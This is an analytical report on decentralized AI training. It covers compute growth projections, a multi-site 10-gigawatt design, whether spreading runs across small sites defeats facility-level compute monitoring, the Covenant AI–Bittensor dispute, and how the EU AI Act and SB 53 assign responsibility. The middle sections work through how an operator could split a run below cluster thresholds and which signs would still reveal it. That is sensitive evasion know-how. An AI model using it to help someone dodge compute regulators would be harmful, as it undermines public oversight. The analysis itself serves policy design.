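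The frontier has probably moved well past Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in December 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, although no company has published a figure that high. Completing it in 100 days would take 580,000 H100s at one site, or 3.5 million spread over 10,000 nodes. A leading company could supply enough chips for the single-site run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the two previous years.

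### Where a decentralized network could find chips

In December 2025, the largest active decentralized network was Covenant AI's Templar, which was training Covenant-72B. Epoch AI put Templar's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, equal to about 900 H100s under the assumptions above. The largest data centers at the time were about 300 times faster.

To judge how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI first looked at volunteers. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, whose participants simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak in 2020 it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at that time. But this is less than three times Templar's speed and equals about 2,400 H100s. In 100 days it would supply 2 × 10^25 FLOP, over 40 times the size of Covenant-72B's run and a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's. After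 a sixfold loss, that would be comparable to a central run of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 took. Folding@home's work was also easier to distribute, because each machine ran its own simulation and didn't have to exchange gradients with the others. Home graphics cards have become much faster since 2020, so a similar number of volunteers could do more today. But matching Grok 4 in 100 days would still take well over a hundred times Folding@home's peak computing power.

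Paying participants attracts far more hardware. Bitcoin pays the owners of the computers that maintain its ledger in digital currency, and this reward has drawn investment in machines and buildings that Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. The machines can't be used for training because their chips perform only one kind of calculation, but the same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. It is doubtful so far that training can offer a large enough reward, since even Covenant-72B attracted fewer participants than planned.

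Enough chips exist for a scattered run the size of Grok 4's. It would need 350,000 H100-equivalents, slightly over 2% of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. The largest single sites held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. Some of the world's stock sits idle for long periods, and methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can use chips that are available only some of the time. But the five largest AI developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, almost two-fifths of the stock, according to the sum of Epoch AI's central estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a decentralized network that wants to rent chips has to bid against them.

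A single donor can supply more computing power than a whole decentralized network. In September 2026, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori gave chips to Marin, an open research project. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model Marin is training uses 23 billion of its weights for each token and will be trained on 18 trillion tokens. That requires about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as the largest decentralized run.

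### When decentralized runs could catch up

In its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. With the frontier growing fivefold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of four annually. If the gap is G, the time to close it is:

T = ln G / ln(d/f)

Here d and f are the yearly growth factors of decentralized and frontier runs. For a gap of 1,000, T is 6.91/1.39, or 5.0 years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which fits a gap closer to 2,000. The result depends heavily on the growth rates:

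| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4-fold | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 20-fold | 6-fold | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 | 13 |
| 2.8-fold | 5-fold | Never | Never |

The 10,000-fold column compares the projected frontier of December 2026, 5 × 10^27 FLOP, with Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Starting from that gap, decentralized training would not catch up with the frontier until 2033, even with 20-fold growth.

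The last row shows recent growth, which has averaged 2.8-fold a year. INTELLECT-1 finished in late 2024 at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and two years later the largest documented decentralized run is still Covenant-72B, which was eight times larger. The earlier rate started from tiny experiments, which are easy to outgrow. The gap is probably widening at present, but the trend rests on a handful of runs, so one well-funded project could change it quickly.

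Decentralized runs growing 20-fold a year would also soon run out of chips. Epoch AI infers from the comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin that these runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their fast growth could last another 3 to 6 years. But at 20-fold a year, they would reach that limit in 1.3 to 2.8 years. The 3-to-6-year estimate fits fourfold annual growth, the rate at which the gap was closing. To catch up in five years, decentralized runs would have to grow about 3 million-fold, roughly 600 times Epoch AI's highest estimate, so its conclusion that they won't reach the frontier this decade looks safe.

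### A company with ten gigawatts

Large companies already have the chips but struggle to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines whether one company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over many sites. Its hypothetical design places data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The data centers would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 chips. Running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's run.

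Like NVIDIA's two-site run, the design combines gradients at every step instead of using DiLoCo, so the model's quality doesn't suffer. The timing works as follows:

1. The model has 72 trillion weights, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, that makes 1.8 million steps.
2. To finish in 100 days, each step can take about 4.8 seconds.
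3. Epoch AI allows another 5% for exchanging gradients, or roughly a quarter of a second.
4. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 million gigabits. A link of 6 million Gbit/s carries it in 190 milliseconds.
5. The signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

The exchange therefore fits, even if no computing happens during it. Each link would be 30 times as fast as MAREA, a major cable under the Atlantic, and 60 million times as fast as a 100 Mbit/s home connection. The network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million for laying the fiber, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips and servers.

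At these prices, a rich company has little need to save bandwidth. A low-communication method that made the run only 0.2% less efficient would waste more money than the entire network costs. Epoch AI's own rule gives a loss of a factor of 1.8 for 23 replicas, which is probably too high for such a large model, but the true loss could easily exceed 0.2%.

Hardware failures are a better reason for a large company to use DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates runs on 2.4 million chips and reports goodput of 40% for data-parallel training that can drop failed chips, compared with 80% for eight learners. Doubling the useful work would more than make up for a 1.5-fold loss from eight replicas. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that even within a single data center, a three-month run above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP would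 lose efficiency because its chips would spend more and more of their time moving data. Larger batches would ease this, and Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than ordinary training does. Companies may therefore adopt such methods for reasons unrelated to distance, and spreading a run over several sites would then take little extra effort.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses. Spreading a run across sites adds network links that can fail and complicates the software for saving progress and scheduling work. A company would also need permits in many states and skilled workers at every site. A single campus can run any training method, including a future one that needs constant communication between all chips. Crusoe, a data-center developer, says its campus under construction in Wyoming could grow from 1.8 to 10 gigawatts.

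The electricity grid gives companies a reason to spread computing over several sites. Applications to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, because smaller loads in several regions are easier to replace. US data centers could draw on 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if they agreed to use less power for about 22 hours a year. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to a gigawatt or more for as long as they can, and to combine sites of several hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each once they need more than 10 gigawatts in total. So far, the largest single sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

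### Who lacks chips and who lacks technique

The leading AI companies have the chips and the techniques to spread a training run across many sites. Those sites would still be huge, because splitting 10 gigawatts between 23 sites leaves hundreds of megawatts at each.

A smaller company or a government that controls tens of thousands of chips in a few dozen places is in a similar position. It can lay or lease fast links, or use Decoupled DiLoCo over ordinary commercial links, where the efficiency loss is modest with so few replicas. Its main problem is getting the chips. For example, thirty sites of 3,000 H100s each could match Grok 4's run in roughly four months if splitting the work halved efficiency.

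Open networks such as Templar have shown that they can coordinate strangers' data-center machines, and the remaining technical losses would be tolerable if chips were plentiful. But for a frontier run they would need several hundred times more hardware, and they lack the money or enthusiasm to attract it. Owners of home computers face the same shortage and greater technical losses, because they also depend on pipelines and compression that reduce quality.

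A decentralized run could more easily reach regulatory thresholds set below the frontier. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes only about 1,200 H100s running for 100 days, and every training operation counts toward it, however little it improves the model. An open network would need to be only slightly larger than Templar was in December 2025 to exceed that threshold, although its model would be weaker than one trained centrally with the same number of FLOP.

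## How far does spreading out a run weaken detection?

Low-communication training defeats facility-level monitoring if four claims are all true:

1. A dangerous model takes a certain amount of compute.
2. An operator can divide that compute among sites that each stay below the cluster threshold.
3. No other sign gives those sites away.
4. Some actor is able and willing to bear the cost.

Supporters of monitoring agree that dangerous models take a lot of compute, because monitoring depends on it. If a small site could train such a model alone, monitoring would fail even without low-communication training. The disagreement is about how finely an operator can split the compute, what else would reveal the sites, and who would try to do this.

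Kryś and colleagues separate four effects of spreading out a run. Compute structuring means dividing computing work into pieces that each fall below a reporting threshold, much as a money launderer splits one large deposit into several small ones. Proliferation means that more groups can train capable models, because they can pool machines instead of building a large site. Detection becomes harder because each site is smaller. Shutdown becomes harder if a run has no central site or coordinator that authorities could order to stop. These effects don't always occur together. A company that structured its computing and kept the model to itself would cause no proliferation. Covenant AI openly invited anyone on the internet to join its run, so the run could be found without satellite imagery.

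### How many sites a cluster threshold leads to

The number of sites, n, follows from a short formula:

n = C / (P × u × t)

C is the run's total FLOP, P is the peak speed that the cluster threshold allows at one site, u is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) must average 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP per second. An H100 running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed delivers about 4 × 10^14, so the run needs about 29,000 H100s. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed, the run would need about half as many.

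The table shows the 16-bit figure divided by each of five thresholds, before any efficiency loss, and does the same for a smaller and a larger run. The highest threshold comes from the revoked US executive order, the lowest from Scher and colleagues, and the other three from two other draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The largest run is the projected frontier of December 2026.

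| Cluster threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites for 10^25 FLOP | Sites for 10^26 FLOP | Sites for 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 29 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 29 | 290 | 15,000 |
| 16 | 180 | 1,800 | 91,000 |

Where the table shows a single site, the operator doesn't need low-communication training. Under the executive order, one site just below the cluster threshold could have reached the training threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The developer would still have had to report the run, but regulators couldn't have used the register of sites to detect a developer who didn't. Even with a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, one unregistered site could perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

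Better algorithms weaken detection further. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 29 sites today will take about three sites in two years and one site in just over three years. At that threshold, algorithmic progress would defeat detection anyway, and low-communication training only makes this happen sooner.

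The table counts operations, as training thresholds do. To match the quality of a central run, a scattered one needs more. Under Epoch AI's rule, every eightfold increase in sites multiplies the required compute by 1.5. If the size of each site is fixed, the operator has to make up the loss with extra sites, which cause a further loss. The number settles at about n^1.24, where n is the number in the table. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, this has a large effect at the lower thresholds:

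| Cluster threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites before loss | Sites after loss | Total H100s after loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 66 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 290 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| 16 | 1,800 | 11,000 | 180,000 |

So a lower cluster threshold forces an evader to obtain more chips as well as more sites. These figures extrapolate far beyond the eight replicas the rule is based on, and the true numbers could be much higher or lower.

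### How well the evidence supports such a division

The evidence that a large run can be spread out is weaker for smaller sites. NVIDIA's run with 340 billion weights kept almost full speed, but it used only two sites. Google DeepMind's run across the United States had eight learners and a much smaller model. Covenant AI's peers needed as few as eight chips each, but their run used about 200 times less compute than a 10^26 FLOP run. Nobody has publicly shown a run near 10^26 FLOP across dozens of sites.

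The most detailed attempt to fill this gap is a simulation, from which Rahman concludes that distributed runs could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold while each site stayed below every proposed cluster threshold. Rahman considers this general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. At that scale, the simulation extrapolates to 10 to 300 times the model sizes and up to 250 times the number of replicas tested in the experiments it is based on.

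Three of Rahman's assumptions favor the evader: that it has enough good training text, is willing to train for years, and uses sites that always finish their work on time. But the results may understate what an evader could do, because the methods are still improving and Covenant-72B did better than the simulator's original settings predicted. The formula that converts lost quality into lost compute comes from smaller runs and could be wrong in either direction.

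It seems safe to accept that an operator can divide a run of 10^26 FLOP among a few sites of 10,000 chips each, and probably among a few dozen sites of 1,000. The claim that an operator could divide it among hundreds or thousands of tiny sites is a forecast.

### What remains visible

Other signs may still reveal the sites, depending on how the operator spreads the run. In the table, a giant campus draws hundreds of megawatts, a mid-sized data center 1 to 10 megawatts, and a small site 0.1 megawatts or less.

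| Sign | Linked giant campuses | Many mid-sized data centers | Capacity rented from several cloud firms | Many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines and substations | Remain | Fade | Remain, but serve many customers | Disappear |
| Cooling equipment | Remains | Distinctive at 10 megawatts, ordinary at 1 | Remains, but serves many customers | Looks ordinary |
| Construction and permits | Remain | Fewer and less distinctive | No new construction | Mostly disappear |
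| New long-distance fiber | Usually needed | May be unnecessary | No new construction | Disappears |
| Records of who controls the chips | Remain, in few hands | Remain, in more hands | Divided between the firms | Remain only if someone tracks small sales |

When a run is spread across linked campuses, each campus still shows almost every sign of a large site. In Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run, the smallest of the 23 sites would still draw 300 megawatts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images of sites above 50 to 100 megawatts show huge flat-roofed halls, substations, rows of backup generators and banks of cooling fans.

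One of its examples is xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 200 to 500 megawatts based on its cooling equipment, and the published figure was 300. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI's permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines.

An image can't show which campuses are working on the same model. Epoch AI notes that even who owns the chips and who uses them may be unclear. A regulator who looked at each campus separately would therefore underestimate the size of the run. But each campus would far exceed most proposed cluster thresholds, so inspectors would have reason to visit each one and ask what it was being used for.

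Even giant sites can be hard to find from space. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for following a known site than for discovering an unknown one, because a data hall can look like any other large building. Clymer's classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, but a real search covers a whole country, where even a low false-alarm rate can flag many other buildings. The first clue often comes from a permit or a news report.

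Mid-sized data centers are harder to detect than large campuses. They may occupy existing buildings in a city or on an industrial estate and lack the features that make a campus stand out. There are also far more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could check a thousand buildings one by one, but checking 30,000 would be much harder. If the threshold were 1,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 29 data centers among thousands, most of them doing ordinary work.

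Other evidence partly makes up for this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using documents from suppliers of specialized data-center components, infrared images, and news reports or social media posts about construction. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chip manufacturers, server makers and distributors. Such records could reveal a site that looks unremarkable from above. However, small sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so they also leave less of this kind of evidence.

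### When the chips belong to someone else

An operator who rents computing from several cloud firms builds no data centers of its own. The firms' data centers may be well known, but an observer can't learn anything about one customer among hundreds from the cooling towers and substations. The useful evidence is in the firms' records of who rents which chips, for how long, and how much data moves between them.

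*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software trained on such records recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who try to mislead it. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers, because each provider sees only part of the work.

Counting chip-hours has the same weakness. One proposal would have each provider track a customer's total and raise a warning at a set fraction of the regulatory threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. If four firms each supplied a quarter, each would count 17.5 million, and none would reach a warning level set at half the total. The firms would have to combine their counts to detect the run. Kryś and colleagues conclude that compute structuring will be hard to detect unless providers share information.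 They also think that checks on customers and workloads are developing too slowly to deal with the risk.

Governments can regulate this kind of access. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) wants to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around export controls. The rule doesn't monitor training, but it makes licensing depend on who the customer is as well as where the chips are. How well such a rule could deal with structuring would depend on whether regulators add up what one customer rents from different firms.

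Renting therefore weakens detection less than it first appears to. It removes the physical signs of a new site but creates records at companies that governments can regulate. The remaining problem is mostly coordination between firms and between countries, which is easier to fix than a lack of evidence.

### When the sites are very small

A search for buildings fails almost completely against sites of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer. These sites need only modest cooling, which they can get from the same general kind of packaged air-conditioning units that 43% of US commercial buildings have. Each site draws about 100 kilowatts of electricity, and millions of mid-size commercial customers draw similar amounts.

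Using more sites gives investigators more chances to find one. If they have a probability p of finding each of n sites, independently of the others, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 29 sites and a 5% chance for each, that is 77%. With 1,800 sites and a 0.1% chance for each, it is 83%. The real figure is probably lower, because sites that one operator sets up in the same way tend to escape notice together.

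Finding one site may also achieve little. Rahman points out that the regulator might be unable to prove that the site belongs to a larger run, and the other sites could continue without it. The discovery helps most if it leads the regulator to the people or purchases behind the whole operation.

A longer run also gives informants and inspectors more opportunities to discover it, as Rahman notes, but shortening it requires more chips and sites, which are themselves a detection risk.

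So the claim that nothing else reveals the sites is false for linked campuses and doubtful for mid-sized and rented data centers. For very small sites, the claim is close to true of the buildings, so detection would have to rely on chips, people and networks.

### Do only a dozen companies matter?

*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that governments could monitor the owners of the chips even if small sites are hard to see. It draws on the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think the fears about detection are overstated. The article reports that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could track these companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went, and cloud firms could share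 data to catch customers who split their work between providers.

The article adds that each site would still be too large to keep secret and that the fiber between the sites would require visible construction. Those points are less convincing now because they apply to training that exchanges full gradients at every step, whereas Google DeepMind's run across the United States needed only links that commercial networks already offer. Much larger models might need faster links, but a low-communication run doesn't necessarily need new cables.

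The argument about ownership is stronger, at least at the frontier. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would take almost 1.5 million H100s before any efficiency loss, nearly as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Very few organizations could assemble that many chips, whether in one place or across many sites, and all of them are well known.

Legal thresholds, however, stay fixed as frontier training runs grow. The 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP are about 0.14% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. If these remaining chips are about as fast as H100s, they could supply more than a hundred runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.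 Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the owners, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

The list of possible violators is therefore short for the largest models of the day and much longer for a fixed limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Watching a dozen companies is enough for a regulator who worries only about the frontier, but not for one who believes that a 10^26 FLOP model will be just as dangerous in 2030 as it is now.

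Transformer also warned that its reassurance might not last, because reinforcement learning requires less communication and its growth could remove the need for both large sites and large fiber projects. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told the publication that this kind of training was still poorly understood. INTELLECT-2 did most of its computing outside the central cluster, which shows that the concern is realistic.

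### Companies, states and non-state groups

An AI company has the chips and the skills but, at present, little reason to hide a training run. The laws in force mostly require documents, evaluations and incident reports, and Rahman puts the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 at $1 million. Splitting a frontier run across tiny sites would waste far more than that. The company would also want to sell the model, and customers, competitors and regulators would soon notice a capable model that matched no declared run.

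A ban would change this calculation, because a company can't comply with a ban by filing a report. But a company that evaded the ban would still have to keep a large staff quiet for months and earn its money back from a product it couldn't openly sell.

Companies also have innocent reasons to spread out a run, such as a shortage of power at any one site. If multi-site training becomes normal, coordination between data centers will no longer be suspicious in itself. Legitimate companies would be easy to observe, but their ordinary traffic would make other operators harder to pick out, which may be their more important effect on detection.

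States are the hardest case. Scher and Thiergart regard well-resourced governments as the main threat to an international agreement. A government can withhold its permits and electricity records from foreign inspectors and close its airspace to their aircraft. Satellites don't need permission, but they work best on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could possibly hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

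At 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only three sites, so the efficiency loss would be small. Low-communication training helps a state hide a run by avoiding a single conspicuous site, but most states would still have to import the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that open rules lead developers to use a few large data centers, whereas a ban would push violators toward secret, highly distributed runs. They conclude that an agreement between rival states may require monitoring even fairly small data centers, such as those with 5,000 chips.

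Non-state groups have far fewer resources. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the six best-known startups in decentralized AI had raised about $145 million, while governments and leading developers are spending tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on large data centers. A secret group also couldn't let strangers find its network and contribute their machines, which is the main advantage of an open network. For most such groups, downloading an existing open-weight model would be far easier than training one. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect decentralized training to matter more for proliferation if the companies that now release open models stop doing so.

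Public training networks are easy to detect because they advertise for participants, and some show their progress on public dashboards, but they are harder to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer designs in which machines coordinate the work themselves, new participants can join without anyone's approval, and training continues when some machines drop out. If such a network could also run the finished model, authorities would have no obvious place to intervene. Large-scale use of an ordinary open-weight model, by contrast, still depends on specialized data centers that a government can reach. As of 2025, no training network had completely removed central coordination, but Prime Intellect had made that an explicit goal.

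## Who can be held responsible for a public run with no single owner?

Regulators can easily find a run that advertises for participants, but they also need to know who has to obey the law and whom they could order to stop. Promoters of these networks often suggest that there is no such person. Bittensor's whitepaper, as quoted in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), describes the network's miners, who supply the computing, as able to "exist globally and anonymously". Nous Research describes its Psyche runs as coordinated "with no human intermediary".

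A public training run can use strangers' machines and let software hand out the tasks. But somebody still has to design the model, choose the training text, write the training program, decide whose contributions count and release the result.

### Who makes the decisions

For Covenant-72B, Covenant AI made most of these decisions. It designed the model, chose the text and prepared it for the peers to download. During the run, when too few peers joined, it held AdamW's step size steady for 13,500 inner steps so that training could continue longer. When the loss stopped improving after about 110,000 inner steps, it cut the outer step size from 1 to 0.65, which helped. It then published the weights under the Apache License, which lets anyone use and modify them.

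Psyche relies more on automation, using smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) to coordinate the participating machines. However, Nous Research remains the developer. It builds the software, and the same announcement that mentions "no human intermediary" also sets out which models the company will train next and which datasets it will mix. For Consilience 40B, participants needed approval to join.

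### How Gauntlet scores and pays participants

Covenant AI couldn't give orders to its peers, so it relied on payments. Gauntlet, the run's scoring system, determines how many tokens of digital currency each peer earns. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version and a test of it on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Its authors include Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, and Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor.

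The scoring falls to validators, who must put up tokens as a stake and face penalties for dishonest work. In each round, a validator does the following:

1. It runs cheap checks on many peers. Each update must arrive on time and in the right format, and a few of the peer's weights must match the validator's own copy. A failure multiplies the peer's reliability score by 0.75.
2. It picks a few peers at random, five in the test run, and measures how much each one's update Δ reduces the loss on a sample of text D: LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D). Here θ is the shared weights and β is a small step size.
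3. It ranks these peers and updates a long-term rating for each, much as chess ratings change after a tournament. The raw scores vary too much between rounds to use directly.
4. It raises or lowers the reliability score depending on whether the update helped more with the peer's assigned text or with other text.
5. It multiplies the rating by the reliability score to get the peer's final score s, and calculates the peer's share of the payment: (s − s_min)² / Σ(s_k − s_min)², where s_min is the lowest score and the sum covers all peers.

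Four peers with scores of 10, 8, 6 and 4 would receive 64%, 29%, 7% and nothing. Without squaring, they would receive 50%, 33%, 17% and nothing. Squaring encourages someone with ten chips to register one strong peer instead of ten weak ones.

This gives the organizers a good deal of control. A peer that ignores the validator's instructions drifts from the shared model, scores badly and earns less. But Gauntlet pays for useful updates, however a peer produces them. Participants in the test run could modify the standard training program and process extra text, and Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the model was trained on 100 to 200 billion tokens. An organizer who knows the total only to within a factor of two would have trouble complying with a rule based on training FLOP.

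Bittensor combines the scores of several validators, but in the early version, only the validator with the largest stake supplied saved copies of the model to newcomers and listed the peers whose updates counted. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralize these jobs too.

### Whom a regulator could reach

A regulator could put pressure on several parties in a run like Covenant-72B:

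| Party | What it controls | What a regulator could order | How the run could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizing team | Code, text, settings and release | Stop the run or disclose information | Others continue with the open code |
| Main validator | Choice of accepted updates | Stop scoring | Another validator takes over |
| Cloudflare | Storage that carries every update | Close accounts or identify customers | Peers switch to another storage company |
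| Cloud firms and chip owners | The peers' machines | Cut off or identify peers | Peers in other countries replace them |
| Token exchanges | Conversion of tokens into money | Freeze accounts or identify customers | Peers trade without an exchange |

Cloudflare is in a particularly strong position because every peer had to store its updates in its own Cloudflare account and publish the access keys. Even peers who were anonymous to Covenant AI were therefore customers of an ordinary company. Few people own eight B200s, so many peers probably rented them from firms that keep customer records.

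An order to any one of these parties might only interrupt the run, but orders to several at once would be much harder to work around, at least until the organizers redesigned the system.

### The split between Covenant AI and Bittensor

In April 2026, a dispute broke out over whether anyone controls Bittensor, which hosts many separate projects, called subnets, each with its own token. Covenant AI ran three subnets, including Templar, which had produced Covenant-72B. On April 9, Dare announced on X that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. He called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie", as quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people jointly manage the keys for network upgrades, and Dare accused Steeves of effectively controlling the group. He also accused Steeves of suspending the subnets' emissions (the newly created tokens that fund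 them), restricting Covenant AI's control over its community channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

Steeves replied on X the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that this had changed their emissions just as anyone's trade would. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts in a channel, saying Dare was removing "genuine, honest criticism". He said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure referred to, and he didn't answer the claim about the three-person group.

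The two men disagree about motives and the extent of Steeves's powers. But by Steeves's own account, he sold tokens in a way that affected the subnets' funding and overruled Dare in Dare's own channel. A large investor can therefore influence a project's income without any special privileges.

Steeves's defenders described him as having even more influence. Will Squires, a co-founder of Macrocosmos, which runs subnets on Bittensor, said that Steeves had funded Templar, written its first incentive system and hired its first team, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. In an interview reported in TAO Daily's *I’m Not Upset or Afraid*, Steeves said he wanted to revive the subnets, perhaps by finding former team members, "shifting stake to their keys and letting them run the validation". He evidently expected to have a say in who would run the validators, which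 determine whose work counts.

Dare also had considerable power. Within hours of the announcement, he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO (Bittensor's main currency), or roughly $10 million, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*. The price of TAO fell 15% in two hours.

Astrid Intelligence, a company with a financial interest in Bittensor, drew the opposite conclusion. In a statement reported by Morningstar's *IN BRIEF*, it argued that because the network kept running, no single participant could disrupt its core functions. BlockEden.xyz adds that miners restarted the three subnets from open-source code without a central operator. The blockchain did survive, and Templar continued as Teutonic, but Teutonic replaced joint training with a contest and produced a far smaller model than planned. If a regulator had closed Covenant AI in April, the network might likewise have carried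 on without the team that had trained its largest model.

Bittensor's rules may change. After the split, Steeves proposed that teams lock up tokens for months or years in exchange for votes and ownership of a subnet. Their rights would shrink over time unless they locked up more. Investors would see earlier if an owner was preparing to leave, but the responsible owner might change during a regulator's investigation.

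### How the EU AI Act and SB 53 would apply

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark, even for free. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), if a consortium or other collaboration has individuals or organizations develop a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the group itself. The Commission decides case by case.

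Covenant AI coordinated its run and released the model under its own name, so it would very probably count as the provider if it offered the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, wherever the company was based. Training took more than the 10^23 FLOP that the EU guidelines use to identify general-purpose models, but far less than the systemic-risk threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), open-source providers in this range have fewer documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if they make money from the model, for example by charging for hosted access. A token that gains value when the model succeeds doesn't clearly match any of the overview's examples.

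The exemption no longer applies above 10^25 FLOP. The coordinator would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reasonably foreseeing that the run would cross the threshold. It would also have to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity. It is hard to see how an open run like Covenant-72B, where every anonymous peer holds a complete copy of the model, could meet the cybersecurity requirement.

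Contests like Teutonic fit the rules less well. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute to do it. If each winner added 10% to the compute used so far, the total would more than double after eight winners without any of them exceeding that threshold. The Commission could still treat the contest's organizer as the coordinator, but the organizer might not know what text the winners had trained on or how much compute they had used.

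California's SB 53 covers a "frontier developer", which the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The word "initiated" helps regulators because it could cover an organizer who starts a run on other people's machines. But the person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the law's training threshold. A court would have to decide whether an organizer "uses" the computing power that strangers contribute. If the organizer doesn't, the law might not cover anyone, because each participant would supply only a fraction of the total.

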